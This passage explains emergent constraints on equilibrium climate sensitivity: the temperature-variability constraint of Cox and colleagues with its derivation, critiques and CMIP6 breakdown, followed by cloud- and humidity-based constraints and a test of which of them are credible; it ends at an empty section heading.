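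A proposed mechanism should explain why differences between models affect X and Y in the same way and why the link holds across timescales, and it needs evidence beyond its plausibility. The most direct test is to change the relevant parameterisation in a model and check whether X and Y move together along the line fitted across models. Another test is whether a model gets the right X for the wrong reason, for example through regional errors that cancel out in the average. In the snow case, the differences between models come from nearly the same regions in the seasonal cycle as under climate change, which makes such cancellation unlikely.

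A relationship is more credible if it holds across different ensembles of models. If it appears when researchers vary the constants in a single model but not across models from different groups, it may reflect only how that model is built.

Demanding proof of a mechanism could lead researchers to discard a constraint only because they lack the data to check it. Williamson and colleagues point out that modelling centres may not have saved the necessary output, and recommend that researchers ask for the missing output instead.

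The target should also depend mainly on one process. Snow albedo feedback meets this condition, but ECS depends on the forcing and several largely independent feedbacks. A model could match the observed X and have a realistic ECS only because a cloud feedback that is too strong offsets another feedback that is too weak. For this reason, some of the researchers behind the snow constraint argue for constraining each feedback separately instead of seeking a single emergent constraint on ECS.

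## Can year-to-year temperature swings reveal climate sensitivity?

*Emergent constraint on equilibrium climate sensitivity from global temperature variability* (Cox, Huntingford and Williamson, 2018) aimed to constrain ECS itself rather than a single feedback such as snow albedo. Its observable was the size and persistence of small year-to-year rises and falls in global temperature. Cox and colleagues derived the link between this observable and ECS from a simple equation, then checked the result against climate models. Many other constraints on ECS have no such theory behind them.

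The relationship was strong in CMIP5 but much weaker in CMIP6. The same three researchers and a colleague later investigated which of their assumptions had failed (Williamson, Cox and colleagues, 2024, *Testing the assumptions in emergent constraints*).

### Why random swings carry information

Gusts of wind move a weight further if it hangs from a weak spring rather than a stiff one, and the weight takes longer to settle. A weak spring also stretches more under a steady load. Someone who knew how strong the gusts were could therefore watch the weight move and estimate how far it would sink under a steady load before anyone added it.

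The fluctuation-dissipation theorem links a system's random fluctuations to its response to a steady push. Climate scientists have tried to apply it since a 1975 paper by Leith. In the climate, weather causes the random fluctuations, and the feedback parameter λ measures how much extra heat the planet radiates per degree of warming. This extra heat loss brings the temperature back down after a warm year and limits the eventual warming from carbon dioxide. A planet with a low λ should therefore have larger, longer-lasting temperature swings and a higher ECS.

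### Deriving the observable

Cox and colleagues started from the Hasselmann model, which treats the atmosphere, land and upper ocean as one well-mixed box with heat capacity C:

C dT/dt = Q − λT

T is the departure of global temperature from its normal value, and Q is the random forcing from weather. They assumed that Q is white noise, so its value at one moment doesn't help predict its value at the next. The strength of this noise is σ_Q.

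The equation determines how long a warm or cold spell lasts. Without new forcing, T shrinks by a factor of e^(−λ/C) each year, so the correlation α between one year's temperature and the next is

α = e^(−λ/C), or −ln α = λ/C

It also determines how large the swings are. Each year, the random forcing adds σ_Q²/C² to the variance of T, and the damping removes a share 2λ/C of the variance already there. The two balance when

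σ_T² = σ_Q² / (2λC)

Both results depend on C as well as λ, so neither is enough on its own. Substituting C = λ / (−ln α) from the first into the second removes C:

σ_T² = σ_Q² (−ln α) / (2λ²)

Cox and colleagues collected the two measurable quantities, σ_T and α, into one metric, Ψ (psi):

Ψ = σ_T / √(−ln α) = σ_Q / (√2 λ)

Since ECS = F/λ, where F is the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide,

ECS = √2 (F / σ_Q) Ψ

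Ψ increases when the swings get larger or last longer. If σ_T is 0.1 °C and α is 0.5, Ψ is 0.12 °C. If α is 0.7 and σ_T is the same, Ψ is 0.17 °C.

If F and σ_Q were the same in every model, ECS would be proportional to Ψ. No one can measure F in the real world, and satellite records are too short for a reliable estimate of σ_Q. Cox and colleagues therefore estimated the slope by regression across the models and checked it against the formula, replacing σ_Q with σ_N, the variability of the energy imbalance at the top of the atmosphere, which they could calculate in each model. This gave a predicted slope of 12.2.

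### The 2018 result

Cox and colleagues used 16 of their 39 historical simulations from CMIP5, one from each modelling centre, so that centres with many runs would not dominate. Where a centre had several models, they chose the one that best matched the observed warming from 1880 to 2016.

Models with high and low ECS could both reproduce the observed warming, because high-ECS models respond more slowly and models also differ in their forcing and in how much heat the ocean absorbs. Cox and colleagues looked instead at the variation around the trend. They moved a 55-year window along each temperature series, subtracted a straight-line fit from the data in each window, calculated Ψ from what was left and averaged the results.

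The correlation between Ψ and ECS was 0.77, and the fitted slope was 12.1, almost exactly the predicted value. Combining the fitted line with Ψ from observed temperatures gave an ECS of 2.8 °C, with a 66% range of 2.2 to 3.4 °C and a 95% range of 1.6 to 4.0 °C. The estimated probability of an ECS above 4 °C was less than one in 40.

Cox and colleagues noted that this reduced the uncertainty by about 60% relative to the IPCC's range at the time, 1.5 to 4.5 °C. Much of that reduction came from the choice of models rather than the temperature record. The 16 models alone have an average ECS of 3.3 °C and a 66% range of about ±0.8 °C. Measuring Ψ narrowed that range by about a quarter and lowered the central estimate by half a degree.

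Cox and colleagues also chose the 55-year window. They tried widths from 45 to 70 years and found that the best estimate of ECS barely changed, but the uncertainty was smallest at about 55. The fitted slope was also closest to the predicted one at that width, which they took as a sign that a 55-year window best separated the trend from the variability. That argument is reasonable, but choosing the width with the smallest uncertainty also tends to make a result look more certain than it is.

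When they used all 39 runs, the relationship was slightly weaker and the ECS estimate was very similar. This was only a mild test, because the additional runs came from other models at the same centres or were repeat runs of the same models.

### How much of the signal came from forced warming?

The derivation applies to a climate disturbed only by random weather. Since 1880, greenhouse gases, air pollution and volcanic eruptions have also raised and lowered the temperature, and subtracting a straight-line trend from 55 years of data may not remove their effects. Two of the three critical comments published in *Nature* later in 2018 focused on this problem.

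In *Climate constraint reflects forced signal*, Po-Chedley, Proistosescu and colleagues (2018) used control runs, in which greenhouse gases and other outside influences stay at pre-industrial levels. All the variation in these runs is internal, so they match the theory better than the historical runs do. Over the full length of the control runs, the correlation between Ψ and ECS was 0.80, which supports the basic idea. But the real record is much shorter. When the researchers drew random 137-year samples, the length of the period Cox and colleagues had used, only about 7% had a correlation of 0.77 or higher. A record of that length contains too much noise to be a strong constraint on its own, so forced changes probably strengthened the relationship in the historical runs.

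The line from the control runs also had a different slope. Putting the observed Ψ into it gave a 95% range of 2.6 to 5.4 °C, much higher than the original. This shows that the original upper limit of 4.0 °C depended on forced changes in the historical runs. It is not a better estimate, because the observed Ψ includes the effects of forcing and the control runs do not.

They also examined ten historical runs of one model. Averaging them cancels most of the random variation and leaves the model's response to forcing, which they could subtract from a single run. Straight-line detrending inflated Ψ relative to this method from about 1950 onwards, when human influence was growing quickly. Using only temperatures up to 1962 raised the central estimate of ECS from 2.8 to 3.3 °C (95% range 1.9 to 4.7 °C).

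Brown, Stolpe and Caldeira (2018), in *Assumptions for emergent constraints*, compared three ways of isolating unforced variability. They found that linear detrending leaves some of the forced response behind, and that removing that response more thoroughly slightly weakens the relationship.

*Cox et al. reply* (Cox, Williamson and colleagues, 2018) accepted this point but argued that the leftover forcing was helpful. If every model receives the same forcing, the more sensitive ones respond more, which increases their Ψ and makes the ordering of the models clearer. The reply showed this by running sets of simple box models, tuned to mimic the CMIP5 models, with and without a shared forcing.

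The reply explains why the correlation is stronger in historical runs, but if Ψ includes the response to greenhouse gases and volcanoes, it no longer measures only natural variability, which is what the derivation describes. The argument also requires the forcing to be the same in every model and in the real world, yet the original paper noted that net forcing varies between models.

### The choice of models

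Po-Chedley and colleagues also questioned the selection of 16 models. Adding six models that Cox and colleagues had listed but not used in their main analysis reduced r² from 0.59 to 0.42 in the historical runs, and from 0.63 to 0.43 in the control runs. The historical relationship could then narrow the models' range by at most 24%, instead of 36%. Adding five more models weakened the relationship further.

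Cox and colleagues had left these models out to avoid counting similar models twice. The critics replied that models from the same centre can have very different values of both Ψ and ECS, so including several does not necessarily favour that centre. Both arguments are reasonable, but a relationship that depends on which model represents each centre is less secure than its correlation suggests.

### What a deep ocean does to the straight line

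The one-box model has a single response time, but the real ocean keeps absorbing heat for centuries. In the third comment, Rypdal and colleagues questioned whether such a simple model could justify the constraint. In *Theoretical foundations of emergent constraints*, Williamson, Cox and Nijsse (2018) addressed this by repeating the derivation with two more realistic models.

The first adds a second box for the deep ocean, at temperature T₀. Heat flows into it at a rate proportional to the temperature difference between the boxes:

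C dT/dt = Q − λT − γ(T − T₀)

Here γ (gamma) measures how easily heat passes into the deep ocean. When researchers fit this model to CMIP5 simulations, it has a fast response time of about four years and a slow one of about 250 years. Year-to-year swings mostly reflect the fast response, which accounts for a share a_f of the total warming, typically about three fifths. The relationship becomes

ECS = √2 (F / (σ_Q a_f)) Ψ

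The share a_f is roughly λ / (λ + γ). Substituting this, and writing ECS as F/λ, gives

Ψ ≈ σ_Q / (√2 (λ + γ))

The deep ocean and the feedbacks therefore both damp the short-term swings, and Ψ measures their combined effect. But once the deep ocean has warmed up, it stops absorbing heat, so ECS depends only on λ. The table shows the effect for a constant σ_Q, with F at 3.93 W/m² and γ at 0.7 W/m² per °C. That value of γ is about what a share of three fifths implies for a typical CMIP5 model. Each value of Ψ is relative to its value when ECS is 3 °C.

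| λ (W/m² per °C) | ECS (°C) | Relative Ψ, one box | Relative Ψ, with a deep ocean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 2.5 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| 1.3 | 3.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.0 | 3.9 | 1.30 | 1.18 |
| 0.7 | 5.6 | 1.86 | 1.43 |

When ECS rises from 3.0 to 5.6 °C, Ψ rises by 86% in the one-box model but by only 43% in a model with a deep ocean. With a deep ocean, Ψ would stay below three times its value at 3 °C even if λ fell to zero and ECS became infinite. Temperature swings therefore distinguish less well between high values of ECS than between low ones, and the high values are the ones the 2018 result was claimed to rule out.

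Williamson, Cox and Nijsse acknowledged that strict proportionality no longer holds but found it a good approximation over the range of the CMIP5 models. The share a_f varied by only about 13% between models, and the factor that multiplies Ψ had almost no correlation with ECS (0.03).

Their other model lets heat diffuse gradually down through a continuous ocean. It reproduces the observed mix of fast and slow temperature variations better than either box model, and its relationship between Ψ and ECS is also nearly linear over the relevant range. The relationship is therefore not just an artefact of the one-box model. It may still curve outside the range of the models, and if it steepens at high ECS, the regression understates the probability of high values.

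The same paper offers an explanation for the different slopes in control and historical runs. In the formula, stronger forcing gives a larger Ψ for the same ECS, and so a shallower line. After the researchers divided Ψ by σ_N, the estimated forcing in each experiment, the two slopes were nearly the same. This fits the critics' finding that forced changes had increased Ψ in the historical runs.

### The relationship in CMIP6

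Schlund and colleagues tested the constraint on the next generation of models and found that r² fell from 0.31 in CMIP5 to 0.01 in CMIP6. Their CMIP5 value is lower than the original 0.59 partly because they used more models than the original 16.

Williamson and colleagues (2024) analysed 15 CMIP5 models and 33 CMIP6 models over 1880 to 2005. The correlation was 0.66 in CMIP5 and 0.31 in CMIP6. A correlation of 0.31 could narrow the range of ECS by 5% at most.

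Even that figure overstates the correlation in the newer models. Many modelling centres run the same historical experiment several times from different starting conditions, and each run has its own random weather. Williamson and colleagues drew 1,000 random combinations of one run from each model. In CMIP6 the average correlation was only 0.18. In CMIP5 individual combinations gave correlations from 0.14 to 0.82, although values near either end were rare. With one run per model, chance alone can make a relationship like this look much stronger or weaker than it is.

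### Which assumption failed

Williamson and colleagues listed three assumptions behind the original derivation:

- The one-box model describes temperature well on timescales from one year up to the 55-year window.
- Detrending leaves only the response to random weather.
- F and σ_Q have no correlation with ECS and vary little compared with Ψ.

They judged the one-box model still adequate, because two-box models fitted CMIP6 as well as they had fitted CMIP5, and Ψ depends mainly on the fast response, which one box captures. They knew the detrending assumption was not strictly true, but it had not been strictly true in CMIP5 either, and the relationship held there.

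This left the third assumption. F had no significant correlation with ECS in either generation. To check σ_Q, they had to estimate it for each model by rearranging the formula for the variance:

σ_Q = σ_T √(2λC)

They took λ from the standard 150-year regression on the run with quadrupled carbon dioxide, and C from the warming in the first five years of that run. The correlation between σ_Q and ECS was −0.09 in CMIP5 and −0.58 in CMIP6. The CMIP6 correlation is very unlikely to arise by chance with 33 models. Control runs gave the same two correlations.

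A negative correlation between σ_Q and ECS hides the relationship between Ψ and ECS. Ψ is proportional to σ_Q × ECS / F, so if two models have the same F, but one has an ECS a third higher and a σ_Q a quarter lower than the other, they have the same Ψ. In the spring analogy, the weights on weaker springs hang in calmer air, so they bob no more than the others.

To test this explanation, Williamson and colleagues built a one-box copy of every CMIP model, using that model's λ, C and σ_Q. They ran the set 250 times, for 200 simulated years each time, and calculated the correlation between Ψ and ECS. The copies reproduced the weaker correlation in CMIP6 reasonably well, though the real models' correlations were towards the upper end of the simulated values in both generations. Experiments with historical forcing gave similar results, and two-box copies performed better than one-box copies.

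They then gave every copy the same σ_Q. The CMIP5 copies still agreed with the real models, but the CMIP6 copies now showed a much stronger correlation than the real CMIP6 models, about as strong as the CMIP5 copies. Since each copy kept its own λ and C, the variation in σ_Q could explain the collapse, while differences in λ and C could not.

### How good is the repair?

Dividing Ψ by each model's σ_Q restored a strong relationship with ECS in both generations. Williamson and colleagues concluded that the theory still applied and that only the assumption about σ_Q had failed.

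The restored correlation is weaker evidence for the theory than it looks. Dividing Ψ by the formula for σ_Q cancels σ_T, the size of the temperature swings, and leaves

Ψ / σ_Q = 1 / √(2λC (−ln α))

This predictor contains λ from the same simulation whose ECS it is meant to predict, and ECS is F/λ. The predictor and ECS would therefore be somewhat correlated even if a model's temperature swings held no information about its sensitivity. Williamson and colleagues report that in CMIP6 most of the predictive skill came from σ_Q and little from Ψ.

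σ_Q is whatever strength of random forcing makes the simple equation match a model's variability, so it also absorbs any errors in the equation. If the swings in CMIP6 models do not grow with ECS for some reason that the equation omits, that would also make σ_Q fall as ECS rises. The experiments with copies show that the mismatch appears in σ_Q, but not what caused it.

Williamson and colleagues speculate that σ_Q includes the effects of clouds that respond to warming within a year. Cloud feedbacks vary more between CMIP6 models than between CMIP5 models, so these effects could have linked σ_Q to ECS in the newer models.

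The 2024 analysis also weakens one of the most impressive results from 2018, the match between the predicted slope of 12.2 and the fitted slope of 12.1. That match relied on using σ_N in place of σ_Q. With σ_Q estimated for each model, the true constant of proportionality was about twice the value in the one-box formula and about 1.3 times that in the two-box formula. Williamson and colleagues note that the typical σ_N they had used is lower than their new estimates of σ_Q, and a lower value makes the predicted line steeper.

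The repair can't yet be used for forecasting. A constraint based on Ψ/σ_Q requires the real Earth's σ_Q, which no one knows how to measure. In principle, Q can be calculated as N + λT, where N is the energy imbalance that satellites measure, but this requires λ, which the constraint is meant to estimate. Williamson and colleagues therefore give no new estimate of ECS, but they hope that researchers will find a measurable stand-in for σ_Q.

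Because the theory specified which quantities had to stay constant across models, researchers could diagnose the failure by checking those quantities one at a time. Nearly all of the eleven constraints that Schlund and colleagues tested also weakened in CMIP6, and many of those have no equation whose assumptions researchers could check this way. But this constraint still failed when the models changed, even though it had a derivation, a plausible mechanism and a slope that matched the prediction.

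### Does the 2026 framework repair the theory?

Ragone and Lucarini (2026), in *A mathematical framework for dynamic emergent constraints in climate science*, distinguish two kinds of constraint. A static constraint relates a future response to the statistics of the undisturbed climate, as Cox and colleagues tried to do with Ψ. A dynamic constraint relates the responses of two quantities to the same forcing, such as the changes in rainfall and temperature as carbon dioxide rises. Their framework covers only dynamic constraints.

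The usual dynamic constraint assumes that the response of Y at any moment is a fixed multiple of the response of X at that moment. Ragone and Lucarini replace the fixed multiple with a weighted sum over the whole history of X:

ΔY(t) = ∫₀ᵗ G(s) ΔX(t − s) ds

G(s) is the weight given to the change in X that occurred s years earlier. The forcing drops out of the equation because X and Y respond to the same forcing. The formula works only if past and present values of X are enough to reconstruct Y. For some pairs of variables, reconstructing Y also requires future values of X, so X cannot serve as a predictor.

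They tested this on a single climate model. They estimated G from 20 simulations in which carbon dioxide doubled suddenly, then used G to predict the results of 20 others in which carbon dioxide rose by 1% a year until it had doubled. With data averaged over ten years or more, global temperature predicted global rainfall almost perfectly. Predicting temperature from rainfall took averages of at least about 20 years. Temperature could also predict the strength of the Atlantic overturning circulation, the system of currents that carries warm water north, but the circulation could not predict temperature at any timescale they tried.

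These results let researchers check whether X can predict Y at all, and over what timescale, but they do not fix the constraint based on temperature swings. Ragone and Lucarini mention the 2018 paper as an example of a static constraint and do not analyse Ψ or σ_Q. Their method avoids the problem of unknown random forcing by using forced changes instead of natural variability, which makes it more like constraints based on observed warming.

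Ragone and Lucarini estimated G within one model and used it to predict the same model's behaviour. To constrain the real climate, as any emergent constraint must, researchers would need to know how much G differs between models and whether the Earth's G resembles theirs. Treating G as similar across models and the Earth relies on the same kind of assumption that failed for σ_Q, which had looked unrelated to ECS across one generation of models but was strongly related to it in the next.

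## Do clouds and humidity in today's climate predict sensitivity?

Most attempts to constrain ECS start from clouds, the main source of disagreement between models, or from the humidity and air currents that control them. Several of these constraints put ECS near 4 °C, well above the 2.8 °C that Cox and colleagues estimated from temperature swings. The physical arguments behind them range from detailed to almost nonexistent. *Evaluating Emergent Constraints on Equilibrium Climate Sensitivity* (Caldwell, Zelinka and Klein, 2018) checked 19 published constraints and judged only four credible.

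### Why low clouds have such a large effect

Over the subtropical oceans, air sinks slowly from high in the atmosphere and warms as it descends. It forms a warm lid, called a temperature inversion, above the cooler, moister air near the sea. Moisture from the sea collects under this lid in the boundary layer, which is up to about 2 km deep. Off the west coasts of the continents, where the water is cold and the inversion strong, low clouds cover most of the sky. Further out to sea, the water is warmer and the inversion weaker, and the clouds break up into scattered cumulus.

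Low clouds reflect a lot of sunlight but trap little heat. Their tops are nearly as warm as the sea surface, so they radiate almost as much heat to space as the sea would. High clouds have cold tops and trap much more heat, which offsets much of the cooling from the sunlight they reflect. When low clouds disappear, more sunlight reaches the sea, but the heat escaping to space increases only slightly.

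*Low-Cloud Feedbacks from Cloud-Controlling Factors* (Klein, Hall and colleagues, 2017), a review of observational studies, reports that low clouds over tropical oceans explain more of the spread in cloud feedback between models than any other type of cloud. Every model has to parameterise the turbulence that sustains these clouds, and the models disagree on the sign of the feedback. In the regions where low clouds occur, their change per degree of global warming adds 1.8 W/m² in one model and removes 0.8 W/m² in another.

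Klein and colleagues estimate from satellite observations that tropical low clouds contribute 0.25 ± 0.18 W/m² per degree to the global feedback (a 90% range). If the IPCC's central λ of 1.16 includes a contribution of 0.25, changing that contribution to 0.07 or 0.43 gives an ECS of 2.9 °C or 4.0 °C. The whole spread in snow feedback between CMIP5 models accounted for a difference of only about 0.4 °C.

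### How mixing can dry out the clouds

Sherwood, Bony and Dufresne (2014), in *Spread in model climate sensitivity traced to atmospheric convective mixing*, proposed that models differ in ECS largely because they differ in how strongly air mixes between the boundary layer and the few kilometres above it.

Moist air can leave the boundary layer in two ways. It can rise in deep clouds, lose most of its water as rain and sink back down dry, or it can rise only a little way and flow out sideways, keeping most of its vapour. This shallow mixing removes water from the layer that feeds the low clouds while producing little rain.

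Evaporation from the sea increases by only about 2% per degree of warming, and the planet's energy budget limits the increase in rainfall, and so in the water carried by the deep route, to about the same rate. Shallow mixing isn't limited in this way. Warmer air holds more vapour, so if the air keeps circulating at the same speed, shallow mixing carries 5 to 7% more water per degree.

As a simplified illustration, suppose that evaporation supplies 100 units of water to the boundary layer, shallow mixing removes M of them and deep clouds remove the rest. If shallow mixing grows by 6% per degree, and evaporation and the deep route by 2%, one degree of warming changes the balance by

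2 − 0.06M − 0.02(100 − M) = −0.04M

The layer loses 0.8 units if M is 20 and 1.6 units if M is 40. Because the extra drying is proportional to the mixing a model already has, measuring today's mixing could help predict how much cloud will disappear.

Sherwood and colleagues measured mixing with two indices. The first, S, covers mixing by clouds too small for the model's grid. Air that arrives 3 km up by shallow mixing is cool and humid, while air that has risen higher, rained and sunk again is warm and dry. They therefore compared the air at about 3 km with the air at about 1.5 km, over the parts of the tropics where air rises fastest:

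S = ½ × (ΔR / 100% − ΔT / 9 °C)

ΔR and ΔT are the differences in relative humidity and temperature, upper level minus lower. If the upper air is 9 °C cooler and its relative humidity is 20 percentage points lower, S is 0.4. The second index, D, covers circulations large enough for the model to simulate directly. It is the ratio of shallow to deep overturning over part of the tropical oceans.

Across 43 models from CMIP3 and CMIP5, the correlation with ECS was 0.50 for S and 0.46 for D. The two indices were almost uncorrelated with each other (0.01), so they carry separate information. Their sum, the lower-tropospheric mixing index (LTMI), had a correlation of 0.68 with ECS and could narrow the models' ECS range by at most 27%. LTMI values from weather balloons and reanalyses (reconstructions of past weather that combine observations with a model) implied a most likely ECS of about 4 °C and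 a lower limit of about 3 °C. All 15 models with an ECS below 3 °C had an LTMI below the observed range.

The researchers also tested part of the mechanism directly, by comparing runs of the present climate with runs about 4 °C warmer in the nine models that had the necessary output. The drying of the boundary layer by small-scale convection increased with warming in every model, by 6 to 30%, while evaporation typically rose by 8%. The increase in drying correlated with S at 0.79. The equivalent correlation for D, across ten models, was only 0.46.

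The link from drying to clouds is less secure. In models with fixed ocean temperatures, LTMI had a correlation of 0.65 with the change in sunlight reflected by tropical clouds. In the smaller set of full models that allowed the same calculation, the correlation was 0.25. The correlation between D and ECS also depends on where D is measured. Sherwood and colleagues left out the warmest oceans because a few models wrongly place much of their shallow ascent there, and including them could lower the correlation to 0.3.

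### How low clouds respond to warmer water

A more direct approach is to observe how low clouds change when the sea below them warms. In *Constraints on Climate Sensitivity from Space-Based Measurements of Low-Cloud Reflection*, Brient and Schneider (2016) measured how the share of sunlight that low clouds reflect varies with sea surface temperature. They defined the low-cloud regions as the quarter of the tropical ocean with the driest air at an altitude of about 5.5 km, since dry air at that height usually means the air is sinking.

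After removing the regular seasonal cycle from the satellite data, Brient and Schneider found that reflection fell by 0.96 ± 0.22% (a 90% range) for each degree of warming at the sea surface. Across 29 CMIP5 models, this quantity correlated with ECS at −0.67, so models whose clouds dim more over warm water tend to have a higher ECS. Brient and Schneider then weighted each model by how well it reproduced the satellite result, rather than reading ECS off a fitted line. This gave a most likely ECS of about 4.0 °C, with a value below 2.3 °C very unlikely.

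Zhai and colleagues (2015) used the seasonal cycle that Brient and Schneider removed. Their observable was the change in low-cloud area per degree of seasonal change in sea surface temperature, over ocean regions of sinking air between 20° and 40° latitude in both hemispheres. Across 27 models from CMIP3 and CMIP5, its correlation with ECS was −0.64. Schlund and colleagues give the original estimate of ECS as 3.90 ± 0.45 °C (one standard deviation).

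The two constraints share a mechanism found in simulations detailed enough to resolve the turbulence inside low clouds. Over warmer water, more moisture flows up into the cloud layer. This strengthens the mixing at the cloud tops, which draws down dry air from above the inversion and thins the cloud. Caldwell and colleagues note that no one has yet shown that the mechanism operates in climate models, whose grids are much coarser.

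Klein and colleagues report that the boundary layer and its clouds adjust to a change in their surroundings within two or three days. By the formula used for snow, a response time of three days makes the seasonal response only about 0.1% weaker than the long-term one. The response time therefore adds little error when researchers use seasonal or year-to-year changes to predict changes over a century.

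The difficulty is that other conditions change along with sea temperature. Klein and colleagues write the change in cloud, ΔC, as a sum over all the conditions xᵢ that control it:

ΔC = Σ (∂C/∂xᵢ) Δxᵢ

∂C/∂xᵢ is how much the cloud changes when only xᵢ changes. Higher sea temperature reduces low cloud, but a stronger inversion increases it, and climate models consistently show the inversion strengthening as the planet warms. The inversion also varies with the seasons, and Zhai and colleagues did not separate its effect from that of temperature. Their observable therefore matches the long-term response only if temperature and the inversion change in the same proportions over the seasons as they do under long-term warming.

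### Constraints with a weaker mechanism

Several other constraints rest on a strong correlation and a less complete explanation.

Volodin (2008) found that CMIP3 models with a high ECS tend to have more cloud over the southern mid-latitudes and less over the tropics. Across 18 models, the difference in cloud cover between the two regions had a correlation of −0.82 with ECS and implied an ECS of 3.6 ± 0.4 °C. Volodin argued that cloud cover falls towards the equator because the sea gets warmer, so global warming should reduce clouds in the same way. Caldwell and colleagues doubt this, because large-scale winds also affect how cloud cover varies with latitude.

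Fasullo and Trenberth (2012) mapped the correlation between ECS and relative humidity from May to August across 16 CMIP3 models, then picked the two zones where it was strongest. The correlation was −0.81 in the dry air several kilometres above the southern subtropics and 0.65 in the moist air nearer the surface around the equator. Caldwell and colleagues found the mechanism behind both correlations unclear and could not predict the sign of either.

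Su and colleagues (2014) scored models by how well they reproduced the observed profile of humidity with height across the tropics and subtropics. They used this as a measure of the Hadley circulation, in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics. The more realistic models had a higher ECS, which gave a best estimate of 4 °C and a lower limit of 3 °C. A change in the circulation would plausibly change clouds, but that does not explain why a model's error in today's circulation should predict the change.

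Tian (2015) estimated ECS using a common error in climate models. The Pacific's main tropical rain belt lies north of the equator, but many models also produce too much rain in a second belt to the south. Across 44 models, those with a stronger southern belt tended to have a lower ECS (correlation −0.64), and this relationship gave a best estimate of 4.0 °C. Tian suggested possible links with Southern Ocean clouds and the Hadley circulation but did not establish a mechanism.

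Lipat and colleagues (2017) had a clearer argument. As the planet warms, the Hadley circulation expands towards the poles, and clearer subtropical skies replace cloudier ones at its edge. Models whose circulation already reaches far south have a smaller area of cloudy ocean for clear skies to replace, so they should warm less. Across 21 CMIP5 models, the correlation between the latitude of the southern edge in summer and ECS was −0.48. They gave no best estimate of ECS.

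### Splitting a correlation into feedbacks

Most of these mechanisms imply that the constraint works through low clouds. If it does, the observable should correlate with ECS because it correlates with low-cloud feedback. Caldwell and colleagues turned this into a test of published constraints.

They first split each model's ECS into contributions from individual feedbacks and from the forcing. Let fᵢ be the strength of feedback i, counted as positive if it adds to the warming, so that λ is minus the sum of all the fᵢ. The six feedbacks are the extra heat that a warmer planet radiates, water vapour, the change in temperature with height, surface albedo, and the effects of clouds on sunlight and on outgoing heat. For models not too far from the average,

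ECS ≈ F̄/λ̄ + F′/λ̄ + (F̄/λ̄²) Σ fᵢ′

A bar marks the average across models, and a prime marks one model's departure from it. With an average F of 3.93 and λ of 1.3, the approximation gives a model whose cloud feedback is 0.2 W/m² per degree above average an extra 0.47 °C from clouds, while the exact formula gives 0.55 °C.

Call each contribution Tⱼ, in degrees. Because the contributions add up to ECS, the correlation between the observable X and ECS also splits into a sum:

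corr(X, ECS) = Σ [σ(Tⱼ) / σ(ECS)] × corr(X, Tⱼ)

Here σ is the standard deviation across models, so each contribution counts in proportion to how much it varies between them. In the CMIP5 models, the weight in square brackets averaged 1.22 for clouds, 0.62 for forcing, 0.43 for water vapour and the temperature profile together, and 0.32 for surface albedo. The weight for clouds can exceed 1 because other contributions partly cancel the cloud contribution.

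The table applies this to three of the constraints in CMIP5. A positive number means a link to higher ECS.

| Constraint | Clouds | Forcing | Everything else | Total correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-cloud reflection (Brient and Schneider) | 0.87 | −0.20 | 0.04 | 0.71 |
| Large-scale mixing, D (Sherwood and colleagues) | 0.46 | −0.15 | 0.09 | 0.40 |
| Hadley circulation edge (Lipat) | 0.39 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.46 |

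Clouds dominate all three. The negative values for forcing may be an artefact of the standard 150-year regression, which estimates forcing and feedback from the same line, so an error in one produces an opposite error in the other.

Caldwell and colleagues then divided each contribution among the models' grid cells, to see whether it came from the region where the proposed mechanism operates. Lipat's mechanism operates at the edge of the southern subtropics. That region did contribute, but most of the correlation came from elsewhere. For low-cloud reflection, the subtropical oceans off the west coasts of continents mattered more than they did for other constraints, but clouds near the equator, in regions of rising air, also contributed an unexpectedly large amount.

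A constraint passed if its correlation came mainly from the process proposed to explain it. As a rule of thumb, the largest contribution had to be at least twice any other. For older constraints, Caldwell and colleagues also checked whether the relationship held in a generation of models that the original researchers had not used.

### Which constraints passed

| Verdict | Constraints | Main reason |
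|---|---|---|
| Credible (4) | D; low-cloud reflection; seasonal low-cloud cover; shallowness of low clouds | Correlation comes mainly from the proposed cloud process |
| Not credible (6) | S; LTMI; Fasullo and Trenberth's two humidity zones; seasonal cycle of temperature; energy balance of the Southern Hemisphere | Wrong process, or relationship lost in other models |
| Uncertain (3) | Hadley circulation edge; year-to-year response of subtropical low cloud; temperature swings | Mixed evidence, or outside the scope of the test |
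| Unclear (6) | Volodin's cloud difference; a later version of it; Su's humidity profile; Tian's rain belt; two measures of error in simulated clouds | No mechanism specific enough to test |

The shallowness constraint builds on the mixing mechanism and uses the share of tropical low clouds with tops below about 500 metres as its observable. In models where this share is larger, convection dries the cloud layer more strongly relative to the turbulence that moistens it, so warming should remove more cloud.

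Sherwood and colleagues' S failed because its correlation with ECS in CMIP5 came mainly from sources other than low clouds. LTMI passed the feedback test, but Caldwell and colleagues rejected it because half of it is S. That is debatable, since LTMI had a correlation of 0.65 with ECS in the CMIP5 models, while the other half, D, had a correlation of only 0.40.

The Southern Hemisphere constraint came from Trenberth and Fasullo (2010), which found that CMIP3 models with a more realistic energy balance in that hemisphere had a higher ECS. The paper attributed this to clouds over the Southern Ocean, but that explanation turned out to be wrong. Later work found that subtropical clouds contributed just as much to the correlation, which nearly vanished in CMIP5.

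Volodin's constraint was the only one of five older constraints to keep a strong correlation in the newer models, but it has no testable mechanism. The two measures of cloud error also lacked one. Their correlations with ECS, −0.71 and −0.74, were among the strongest in the study, but each came from only nine models.

A credible constraint may still not narrow the range of ECS much. The next table gives the correlations Caldwell and colleagues calculated for the CMIP5 models, and the most that a correlation of each size could narrow that range.

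| Credible constraint | Models | Correlation with ECS | Largest possible narrowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seasonal low-cloud cover (Zhai) | 15 | −0.73 | 32% |
| Low-cloud reflection (Brient and Schneider) | 28 | −0.71 | 30% |
| Large-scale mixing, D (Sherwood and colleagues) | 26 | 0.40 | 8% |
| Shallowness of low clouds | 21 | 0.38 | 8% |

The shallowness result also depends heavily on the choice of models. When Caldwell and colleagues excluded models for which their method of separating the feedbacks was inaccurate, the correlation was 0.05. It rose to 0.38 when they included every model. But the correlation for the year-to-year response of subtropical low cloud weakened from −0.63 to −0.29, and they classed that constraint as uncertain. They call all their verdicts tentative for this reason.

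The feedback test is also easier to pass for a mechanism that involves clouds. Clouds account for so much of the spread in ECS that almost anything strongly correlated with ECS will also correlate with cloud feedback. Cox and colleagues derived their constraint based on temperature swings without reference to clouds, yet most of its correlation came from the effect of clouds on sunlight. The test can show that a proposed process does not explain the correlation, as it did for S, but passing it rules out only some of the ways a cloud constraint could be wrong.

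### Why most of them pointed to high sensitivity

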